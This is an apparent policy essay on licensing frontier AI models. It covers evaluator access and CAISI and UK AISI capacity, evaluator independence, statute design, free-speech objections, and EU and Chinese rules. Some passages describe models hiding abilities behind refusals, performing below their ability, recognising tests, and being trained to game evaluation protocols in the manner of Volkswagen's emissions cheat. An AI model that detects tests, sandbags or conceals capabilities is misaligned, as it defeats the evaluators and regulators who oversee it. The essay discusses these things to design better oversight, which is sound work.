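To disprove a developer's safety case, testers need access to the relevant parts of the model, and the skilled staff and time to examine them. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain already test some models before release, but mostly because developers voluntarily give them access.

### Kinds of access

The scientists asked for audits in the IDAIS statements, and in London they also asked for the authorities to have early access. Bengio and colleagues are more specific and want regulators to require developers to give external auditors on-site, "white-box" and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development. A government that did its own testing would need the same access.

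An ordinary user can only send a request and read the answer. A tester with white-box access can also examine the model's parameters and the signals inside it as it works. Fine-tuning access lets the tester train the model further on examples they choose.

| Access | What a tester can do | What a tester might miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| A version with safeguards reduced | Ask directly for dangerous work | Abilities behind the model's refusals |
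| Fine-tuning | Train away refusals, or train the model to try harder | Abilities that remain hidden in the version the developer supplied |
| White-box | Read or alter the model's internal signals | Signs that the model recognised the test |
| On-site | Use the developer's own tools and question its engineers | Internal versions of the model and how staff use them |
| From the start of development | Test early versions and follow training decisions | When an ability appeared, and why |
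| Staff and records | Compare the developer's claims with its logs | Bad results that the developer left out |

Suppose a tester uses the public interface to ask a model to attack 100 flawed programs, and the model scores zero because it refuses every time. It refuses because, late in training, the developer rewarded it for turning down such requests. That training may have changed the model's behavior without removing what it had already learned about software flaws.

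The tester then fine-tunes a copy on 200 conversations in which an assistant agrees to do security work. None of them contains a solution to any of the 100 tasks. The new copy completes 40 attacks. The conversations could hardly have taught it 40 different attacks, so the original model probably had most of that ability already. The developer now has to argue that its safeguards will prevent such attacks, because it can no longer argue that the model is incapable of them.

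Developers can save testers some of this work by supplying a version without the usual safeguards. But a tester who can't fine-tune that version has to trust that the developer removed the refusals properly, and can't easily check whether the model is performing below its ability.

Deeper access also creates a security problem, because each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Developers therefore have good reason to want testers to work on site. But a developer can watch tests that run on its own computers, and the government may want to keep its test questions secret, especially if they draw on classified knowledge of weapons. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit, are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

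Evaluators also need information that they can't get by testing the model. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require incident reports, whistleblower protection, and registration of key information about frontier models and their training data, and to monitor the use of supercomputers. Whistleblower protection may be especially useful to evaluators, who can't ask for the log of a failed test unless they know the test took place.

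### CAISI's agreements and record

MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Meta is not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer now takes part.

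By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figure appears to include tests done after release, so it is not a count of models tested before release.

Developers frequently gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. This is much better than public access, but NIST did not announce any right to fine-tune models or examine their internals, or any minimum testing time. It described the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so developers do not have to act on CAISI's findings.

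Companies have their own reasons to cooperate. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Natasha Crampton, who oversees Microsoft's AI safety and ethics policies, said rigorous testing is essential to building trust in advanced AI. A company may also learn about a flaw before its customers do. These motives are strong when a test is likely to go well or to find something the company can fix cheaply, but weaker when a bad result could delay an important product.

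CAISI has been less stable than its list of agreements suggests. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director in April 2026 after four days. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

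The centre also has no permanent basis in law. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre, which the government has meanwhile renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

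### The British institute

The UK AISI has had more money than CAISI, and its work is better documented publicly. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget of $10 million a year at about an eighth of AISI's, which would make AISI's around $80 million. Microsoft signed a testing agreement with AISI similar to its American one.

Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. In April 2026, AISI published a report on the model with enough detail for an outsider to work out how uncertain the results were. A newer version got better results in May, so a government that relied only on the April report would have had outdated information within weeks.

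The institute got this access through cooperation, which does not always give officials the models they need. Weeks after Mythos came out, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use it, according to the think tank IFP, which blames the government's lack of preparation.

### Money and people

CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. IFP counts about $15 million for 2026, because the centre can also draw on a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and one that could do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million.

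IFP assumes that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore requires a budget of about $454,000 a year (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). The table's staff figures for each proposal are estimates based on these assumptions, not CAISI's actual numbers.

| Annual funding | Source of the figure | Staff it could support | Money for computing |
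|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, 2026 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $27 million | Administration's request for 2027 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped centre | 185 | $5.7 million |

At $10 per million tokens, the 30 billion tokens needed for 300 attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks would cost $300,000. A centre with $1 million a year for computing could therefore afford only three such tests unless developers let it use their models for free.

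Even $84 million may not be enough. IFP assumes that tests will last many years before they need major updates, so the centre could move engineers to other work once the tests are built. Britain's experience suggests that tests go out of date sooner, since AISI's longest hacking tasks are already too easy for the best models. IFP's figure also includes no money for the lawyers who would have to defend a refusal in court. On the other hand, it does include work that a licensing authority could leave to others, such as promoting American standards abroad, and it sets aside only $13.7 million for staff to run evaluations and monitor AI progress.

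Politicians from both parties have accepted that the current budget is too small. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the House bill, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

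Money would solve only part of the recruitment problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that the people who can test models could easily earn more in private companies. He wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". This would bring in people who know how the latest models work, but an evaluator who expects to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to offend it.

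Burns's case makes recruitment even harder. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Other researchers who might accept a lower salary for public service now have to consider that they could lose the job in their first week because of a past employer.

### How long a test takes

Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Computers can run many attempts at once, so the slow part of a test is often reading what the model did. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed.

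Suppose a test has 300 attempts and a specialist needs two hours to read each one. That comes to 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. Four people working on it full-time would need about four weeks, nearly the whole 30 days, for a single test of a single risk. They might also have to repeat some of the work if the developer updated the model during the month.

Testers could save time by looking only at final results, but they would miss a lot. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. It might, for example, have sent the customer's passport details to the wrong website.

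Early access would help more than a longer deadline. Evaluators who had followed a model since its training began could develop their tools using earlier versions and spend the final month looking for changes. They would also know which of the developer's results to doubt.

### Where the expertise could come from

Bengio and colleagues were partly too pessimistic when they doubted that governments could quickly build the expertise they need. AISI has built tests that developers cannot dismiss as amateurish, and CAISI completed its evaluations on a very small budget. Governments have shown that they can hire good testers, though the American government has had trouble keeping the institution that employs them stable. The paper's doubts also covered judging what a model's hacking skill will do to society, which is harder than measuring the skill.

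A state evaluator can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, and it doesn't need developers as paying clients. Both advantages are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is right about classified tests, although a government could give selected auditors clearances, as it does for defence contractors. CAISI also lacks capacity.

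Accredited private auditors could grow faster, because they can pay market salaries. A government would approve firms that met its standards, and developers would have to hire one. But developers could choose lenient auditors, and strict ones would lose work. The authority could fix this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute. It would still need its own experts to decide which firms deserve accreditation and to notice when one does poor work.

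The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and the terms of their government funding restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Adding an assessor takes time, but it would also separate two jobs that the executive order gives the director of the National Security Agency, who helps set the standard for a covered model and then decides which models meet it.

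Bengio and colleagues prefer that the developer make the case that a model is safe and that government experts review it. This requires the fewest government testers, but reviewers who cannot repeat any tests must trust the developer's measurements.

Spot checks would reduce this problem with little extra work. If an authority repeats a random fifth of the developer's tests, the chance that it repeats at least one of *k* misleading tests is about 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That is 20% for one misleading test, about 67% for five and about 89% for ten. Spot checks are therefore likely to catch habitual misreporting but would usually miss a single false result, even a crucial one, so the authority should always repeat the tests on which the safety case most depends.

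All three arrangements therefore need a small, permanent state team. A licensing authority that cannot run an important test itself will have trouble refusing a licence when the developer and its auditor both say the model is safe.

### What independence requires

Evaluators need a right to access so that they can criticise a developer without risking losing future access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press notes that their companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. The danger is greatest for small organisations whose work depends on seeing new models early. Even without a threat from the company, an evaluator might soften a report because it expects to need access again in three months.

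Computing power creates a similar dependence. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. METR has published findings awkward for developers, so the credits do not prove bias. But an authority that licensed models would need to buy its computing power with public money, or require developers to provide a fixed amount that they could not reduce after a bad report.

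Hatheway proposes a network of university and non-profit institutes with their own computers and steady funding from governments and philanthropists. They would publish their methods and results, and examine harms that security agencies tend to neglect, such as breaches of privacy. The institutes could also check each other's findings. But giving each one deep access to unreleased models would make a leak more likely, so it may be better to let them retest models after release and keep the most sensitive work in a few secure places.

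Recruits will probably keep coming from the developers, because most of the experience is there. Nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway. A ban on former company staff would leave an authority short of people who know how developers train and test models. More practical rules would require evaluators to sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a time, and delay their return to a company whose models they had judged.

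An evaluator's duties can also conflict. The tasks of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) include testing American models for security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If its staff found a serious danger in an American model, they would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A licensing authority for AI should regulate the industry without also promoting it.

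Evaluators need independence from politicians as well as from companies, because politicians could suppress their results. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could happen. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish unclassified results would make interference harder. Publication would also let Congress and other scientists see when a government had licensed a model against its own evaluators' advice.

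## The legal powers a licence requires, and the objections

A government needs a law that lets it forbid a model's release, and in the United States Congress has to pass that law. De Mooy notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that an executive order can't create a licensing regime that no existing statute authorises. Mark and Scher, who examine the legal risks of such a regime in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), also conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation.

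A minimum statute has about ten parts. The scientists' documents cover some of them.

| Part of the statute | What goes wrong without it | In the Ditchley, Beijing, *Science* and Venice texts |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit | The developer with the most to hide stays away | All four, in some form |
| Standstill duty | The developer releases the model during the review | Ditchley, in effect; an option in Venice |
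| Published criteria | Nobody knows in advance what will pass | Partly: red lines, thresholds and codes of practice |
| Deadline and a rule for silence | A review can become a ban that nobody has to defend | No |
| Power to refuse or attach conditions | The authority can only advise | Ditchley, in effect; *Science*, for some future systems; an option in Venice |
| Power to suspend and revoke | A model stays in use after someone finds it dangerous | Ditchley, Beijing and *Science* |
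| Penalties | Breaking the law becomes a business expense | Liability in *Science*; lost market access in Beijing and Venice; no fines |
| Protection of secrets | Thieves can steal from the authority what they can't get from developers | Only as a research topic, in Venice |
| Written reasons | A developer can't tell a mistake from a grudge | No |
| Appeal | Nobody corrects either one | No |

The signatories covered most of the powers an authority needs to restrain developers, but left out most of the rules that would limit the authority itself. These gaps are understandable in short statements written mainly by computer scientists, and any competent legislature would fill them, but several of the best objections to licensing concern them.

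### How medicines and aircraft do it

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Salvador (2024) retells this history in *Certified Safe*, a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI.

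The 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did not, the company could start selling. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that a drug works. It also ended approval by default, so companies now have to wait for the agency to approve a drug before selling it.

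The manufacturer of a new type of aircraft brings its design to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early, and the two agree on tests that would show the plane meets each federal requirement. Salvador bases his plan for AI mainly on this process.

| | New drug | New type of aircraft | Frontier model, in Salvador's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | All its trial results | A design, then evidence for each requirement | A training plan with forecasts of capability, then evidence for each requirement |
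| What needs permission | Human trials, then sale | Production and sale | Training, then release |
| Time | 6 to 10 months for the final review | Usually years, alongside development | Stages before, during and after training |
| What a refusal looks like | A letter listing the deficiencies, after which the company can try again | No certificate until the plane meets every requirement | No "deployment card", the document that sets the terms of release |

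Other industries already license risky work on unfinished products. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that experimental aircraft need a special certificate for test flights. Most American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and admit inspectors. These are probably better models than the approval of a finished drug for licensing the training and internal use of AI.

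### Where the comparison breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses and weighs its benefits against its risks, so it can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that prolongs lives. A general-purpose model has no particular use whose benefits can be weighed against its risks. If the licensing authority judges only safety, its staff will get the blame for disasters but not for delayed cures, so they will tend to refuse too many licences. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus, an AI researcher who has urged Congress since 2023 to require testing before release, suggests an approach based on the FDA's cost-benefit analysis. That would be fairer, but somebody would have to estimate the benefits of a product with so many uses.

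Aircraft rules also rest on decades of crash investigations. Salvador lists five main difficulties with his plan, including writing a complete list of requirements for AI and designing reliable experiments to test them. A thief who steals an airliner's drawings still needs a factory to build it, but copying a model's weights gives the thief the finished product, which is a strong reason for a licence to cover security before training begins.

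A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a ten-month review is short by comparison. If the length of the tasks that the best AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost sixfold in ten months, and a developer might no longer want to sell a model by the time an authority approved it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that licensing was justified only where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They feared that licensing would be too burdensome for the models of the time. The evidence of risk is much stronger now that models have taken over simulated company networks, although people still disagree about whether weaker rules would be enough.

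### Making the duty to submit work

A statute has to specify which event triggers the duty to submit a model. Developers often use a new model internally and give it to paid testers before announcing it, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that this blurs the line between development and deployment. A company could keep calling a model experimental while 10,000 people used it. For models above the early-warning threshold, the law could treat any use outside a named test team as a release.

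The authority could also license the company, as regulators license banks without approving each loan. A company licence would cover security and internal use between releases, but it would give the authority little say over any one model, so the most dangerous models would still need their own licences.

Penalties have to exceed what a developer gains by breaking the rules. If a company with annual revenue of $60 billion has a new model that would add 10%, or $500 million a month, releasing it three months early is worth $1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has an even chance of avoiding punishment, the fine must be more than $3 billion, or 5% of its annual revenue, to make early release unprofitable, so a maximum fine of a few million dollars would not deter it.

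Anderljung and colleagues list enforcement tools of varying severity from other industries, including publishing the names of offenders, barring people from running public companies, and revoking licences. An authority needs several of these because it will hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and if its only other option were a warning letter, it would probably rely mostly on warnings.

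The duty to submit also means that the regulator holds developers' secrets. A safety case covering cyberattacks, for example, may describe the weakest points in a developer's defences. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only what they clearly need and share it with few people. Salvador also wants security rules for the regulator's own staff, partly to protect competition between developers.

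### Unreliable tests as a legal standard

A developer's lawyer could quote Bengio and colleagues in court on the limits of testing and argue that nobody can comply with a standard that no evidence can satisfy. Worse, such a standard would let officials refuse any model they disliked.

Publishing the tests would help developers prepare for them but also cheat on them. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Developers who know the protocol might train their models to do something similar. The reader added that if the authority keeps the tests secret and changes them often, other people will call it unaccountable and corrupt.

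De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, has a good answer to this dilemma, which is to publish the threshold and keep the test secret. American export controls worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI authority could announce that it will refuse any model that takes over a medium-sized company network in more than 5% of attempts, without revealing the network used in the test. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review.

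A clear standard doesn't make the tests more accurate, but law often relies on imperfect evidence. Drug trials can miss rare side effects, and the FDA has withdrawn drugs it once approved. A judge reviewing the refusal of a licence needs to know only whether the authority had reasonable grounds under the law, not whether the model is dangerous. The statute should therefore list the risks that justify a refusal and require the authority to identify which claim in the safety case failed.

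Such a refusal would be easy to defend if testers had watched the model carry out the attack, but much harder if the authority only suspected that the model had hidden its abilities.

### Delay and lost benefits

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Delay does harm even if the industry survives. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers get similar tools, and one that speeds up medical research might save lives each month. Anderljung and colleagues add that regulation could burden research on AI safety and so worsen the problem it is meant to solve.

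The disagreement is about whether licensing would prevent enough harm to justify the delays. Suppose a licence delays 20 models a year by a month each, and each model would have provided $1 billion in extra benefits during that month. The delays cost $20 billion a year, which would be worth it if licensing reduced the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by two percentage points. Someone who thinks it would reduce the chance by only a tenth of a point should accept no more than $1 billion a year in delays. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but the calculation shows that supporters of licensing have to believe both that catastrophe is reasonably likely and that the tests would often prevent it.

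A deadline limits how long a review can delay a release. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to assess models. Developers would at first give it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before entering the American market. De Mooy thinks that if the government hasn't decided by the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model, unless officials invoke a defined legal power and explain why.

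Automatic approval when the authority misses its deadline is a sensible rule for most models, because it makes the authority bear the consequences of its own delays. But politicians could get the most dangerous models approved by cutting the authority's budget until it missed its deadlines. Under the opposite default, which the FDA uses, models stay on hold until they are approved, so the same cut could stop the industry. A compromise would be to keep the riskiest models on hold after the deadline but let the developer go straight to a court, which would have to rule within two weeks.

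The law also has to specify when the review period starts. De Mooy writes that during the government's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026, nobody had defined when the period started, what justified an extension or what happened when time ran out. The period should start when the authority has a complete application, and the authority should have only a few days to tell the developer what is missing. Otherwise it could delay the start indefinitely by asking for more documents.

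### Political abuse

An official with the power to stop a release can use it to punish a company for its politics. Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the American government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

The events of 2026 give this objection some force. Lee reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy, and customers had no warning and no published way to regain access. The government then approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during a preview period. Conner reports in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the administration still hasn't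 published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

But these decisions happened without a licensing law, so they are also an argument for having one. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an earlier case in which the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Mowshowitz cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who warns that informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. Mowshowitz agrees, and supports a formal regime that covers only the largest models and is hard to abuse.

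De Mooy's five questions are a useful test of whether a regime is difficult to abuse. Besides asking which models are covered and how long a review can last, she asks:

- who gets early access to a model, and by what criteria
- what a developer can do if it thinks a decision is wrong
- what the public will learn, and when

Roughly 100 organisations had early access when she wrote, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A company without early access to a model that can find software flaws may be at a disadvantage to a competitor that has it.

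She also wants the authority limited to five outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The authority would give written reasons for each decision, and a different body would hear appeals. It would also publish yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the authority stopped reporting, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and after repeated failures its powers could expire unless Congress renewed them.

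Most of these safeguards would cost little, and the scientists could add them to their proposals without weakening them. The safeguards wouldn't stop a government determined to ignore the law, but they would make abuse easier to prove. They are weakest in national security cases, where officials could black out most of the written reasons. A judge with a security clearance should be able to read the full version.

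### Large firms and capture

Licensing may protect the companies it is supposed to control. If an application cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million run. According to Salvador, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that they supported some form of approval. Established companies have often welcomed rules that keep rivals out. The Advocates, a libertarian group, argue in *Freedom First* that a market of two or three large platforms under rules those platforms helped to write is "a captured one". They see a variety of developers as a safeguard because independent researchers can then examine the dominant systems. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) similarly argues for open models, which the institute expects to increase competition.

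Bengio and colleagues propose concentrating on the few most powerful systems. This protects universities and small start-ups, but it doesn't help a growing company that is about to cross the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. The authority could also charge fees in proportion to the cost of training.

Capture can happen even when nobody intends it. When the White House considered letting technology executives help design its review, Hatheway objected that a process designed with the companies under review wouldn't be independent. The FAA left much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the plane later crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Salvador nonetheless praises the agency's record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, when he was writing. The FAA relied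 on Boeing's employees because they knew the plane best, and Bengio and colleagues give the same reason for having developers write safety cases.

Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators rotate their staff between roles and involve many interest groups in writing the rules. These measures help, but regulators still need staff who can repeat a developer's tests.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. A classic example is requiring a licence to publish. *LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on the blog Bet On It, goes further and argues that because language models produce words, the government has no more right to regulate them than to regulate the *New York Times*. The post nevertheless predicts that the Supreme Court will side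 with the government. Several readers replied that most regulation concerns conduct, such as safety testing, and that AI agents do much more than talk.

The nearest precedent is inconclusive. In the 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. He sued, and a judge ruled that code is speech. An appeals panel also found the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but it never finished the rehearing because the government had relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley*, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code does.

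Model weights may get less First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct machines. The Abundance Institute disagrees, at least in part, and says the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication of open models. Salib, a legal scholar, thinks that model outputs are not themselves protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating, but that they get the weaker protection courts give to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers.

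Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms but not model weights. A law that required a licence to release a model would therefore be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that stopped researchers from publishing how to train it. To block publication of research, the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage, which it failed to do in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

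Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licence, whether or not weights count as speech. Mark and Scher list four protections that courts require when a licence restricts speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. De Mooy asks for most of the same protections on grounds of fairness, so a law that met her criteria would already satisfy much of what the courts require.

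The serious conflict is over the burden of proof, which Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry. A statute could require the developer to submit a safety case, then require the authority to justify any refusal in court. But the developer might then win close cases, which the scientists wanted to avoid.

Courts don't require these safeguards when a law is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates the time, place or manner of speech regardless of its message. A limit on loudspeaker volume is one example. A test of whether a model can copy itself or break into a network would probably be content-neutral, but a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon might not be, because the result depends on the content of the text. If the test isn't content-neutral, the government would have to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

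The government might succeed in defending a licensing requirement in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, and didn't require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could cover help with biological weapons, though some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

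Persuasion would be the hardest capability to license. Bengio and colleagues include large-scale persuasion among the dangers that auditors should look for, but a government that refused to license a model because it was too persuasive would come close to licensing political speech. A legislature that wanted its law to survive in court should probably not make persuasion a ground for refusal.

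## How far current laws and government schemes go

As of December 2026, China requires something close to a licence before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but its tests mostly concern what the chatbot writes, not whether it could carry out a cyberattack or escape control. The European Union can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model after release, but it doesn't approve models beforehand. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, while California and some other states require developers to disclose how they manage risks.

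### The European Union supervises developers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, even if it is still training the model. Article 55 of the Act also requires it to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer runs these tests itself and can release the model without waiting for the Commission to reply.

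The Commission's AI Office can ask for the developer's documents. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer has complied, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that the Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to internal systems, and that developers must remove technical restrictions that hinder the evaluation. As written, these powers come close to the white-box access that Bengio and colleagues want for auditors.

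Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

These are strong powers, but they amount to supervision, because the model can stay on sale until the Commission acts. In the same way, the owner of the sandwich shop would write her own hygiene plan and open when she liked, and an inspector could close the kitchen later with good enough reason. A licence would require the authority's approval before the model went on sale.

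The difference matters most when an investigation is slow, because the developer may already have replaced the model by the time the Commission acts.

A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company in the earlier example, with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. That is more than the $1.5 billion it would gain by releasing a model three months early, but if it has an even chance of avoiding punishment, the expected fine is at most $0.9 billion. The threat of losing the European market for that model is probably a better deterrent.

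Most of the large Western developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. Companies that accept the code's safety chapter promise to write a report before releasing each model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, and to give the report to the AI Office. The report resembles a safety case, but the office doesn't have to approve it.

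The Act has two gaps that the scientists' documents would partly close. It largely doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer that uses a powerful model only within its own organisation usually isn't bound by these duties. Mills also notes that the EU hasn't specified which test methods would satisfy the Act. A developer can therefore run an evaluation in good faith without knowing whether the AI Office would accept the result.

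### China checks public services before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

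Although this is officially a filing, it works much like approval before release. Officials review the material, often ask for changes, and publish lists of the services that have completed the process. Companies wait for the result before they launch. Hundreds of services have completed the filing.

A Chinese standards committee known as TC260 set out the content of the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard has since replaced its document. The committee listed 31 risks in five groups:

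- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government
- discrimination
- commercial offences, such as leaking trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, including their privacy
- answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine

Under the 2024 document, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The committee also wanted to prevent excessive caution, so the model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions.

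This is a sensible measurement for ordinary content, because a random sample of 1,000 answers estimates a pass rate near 90% to within about two percentage points. But a 90% standard would be useless for the Beijing red lines, because a model could pass even if it gave good advice on making a biological weapon one time in ten when asked.

In the same document, the committee also tells companies to watch for extreme risks, such as AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons. These dangers closely resemble the red lines that IDAIS signatories agreed in Beijing a month later. However, none of the 31 risks in the assessment covers whether a model has these abilities, so a company can pass without measuring them.

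The rules also exclude research and internal use that doesn't serve the public. A large company can therefore use a model internally without the clearance a small company needs for a far less capable public chatbot. After launch, the authorities can order a company to correct its service and suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious. Other penalties depend mainly on China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

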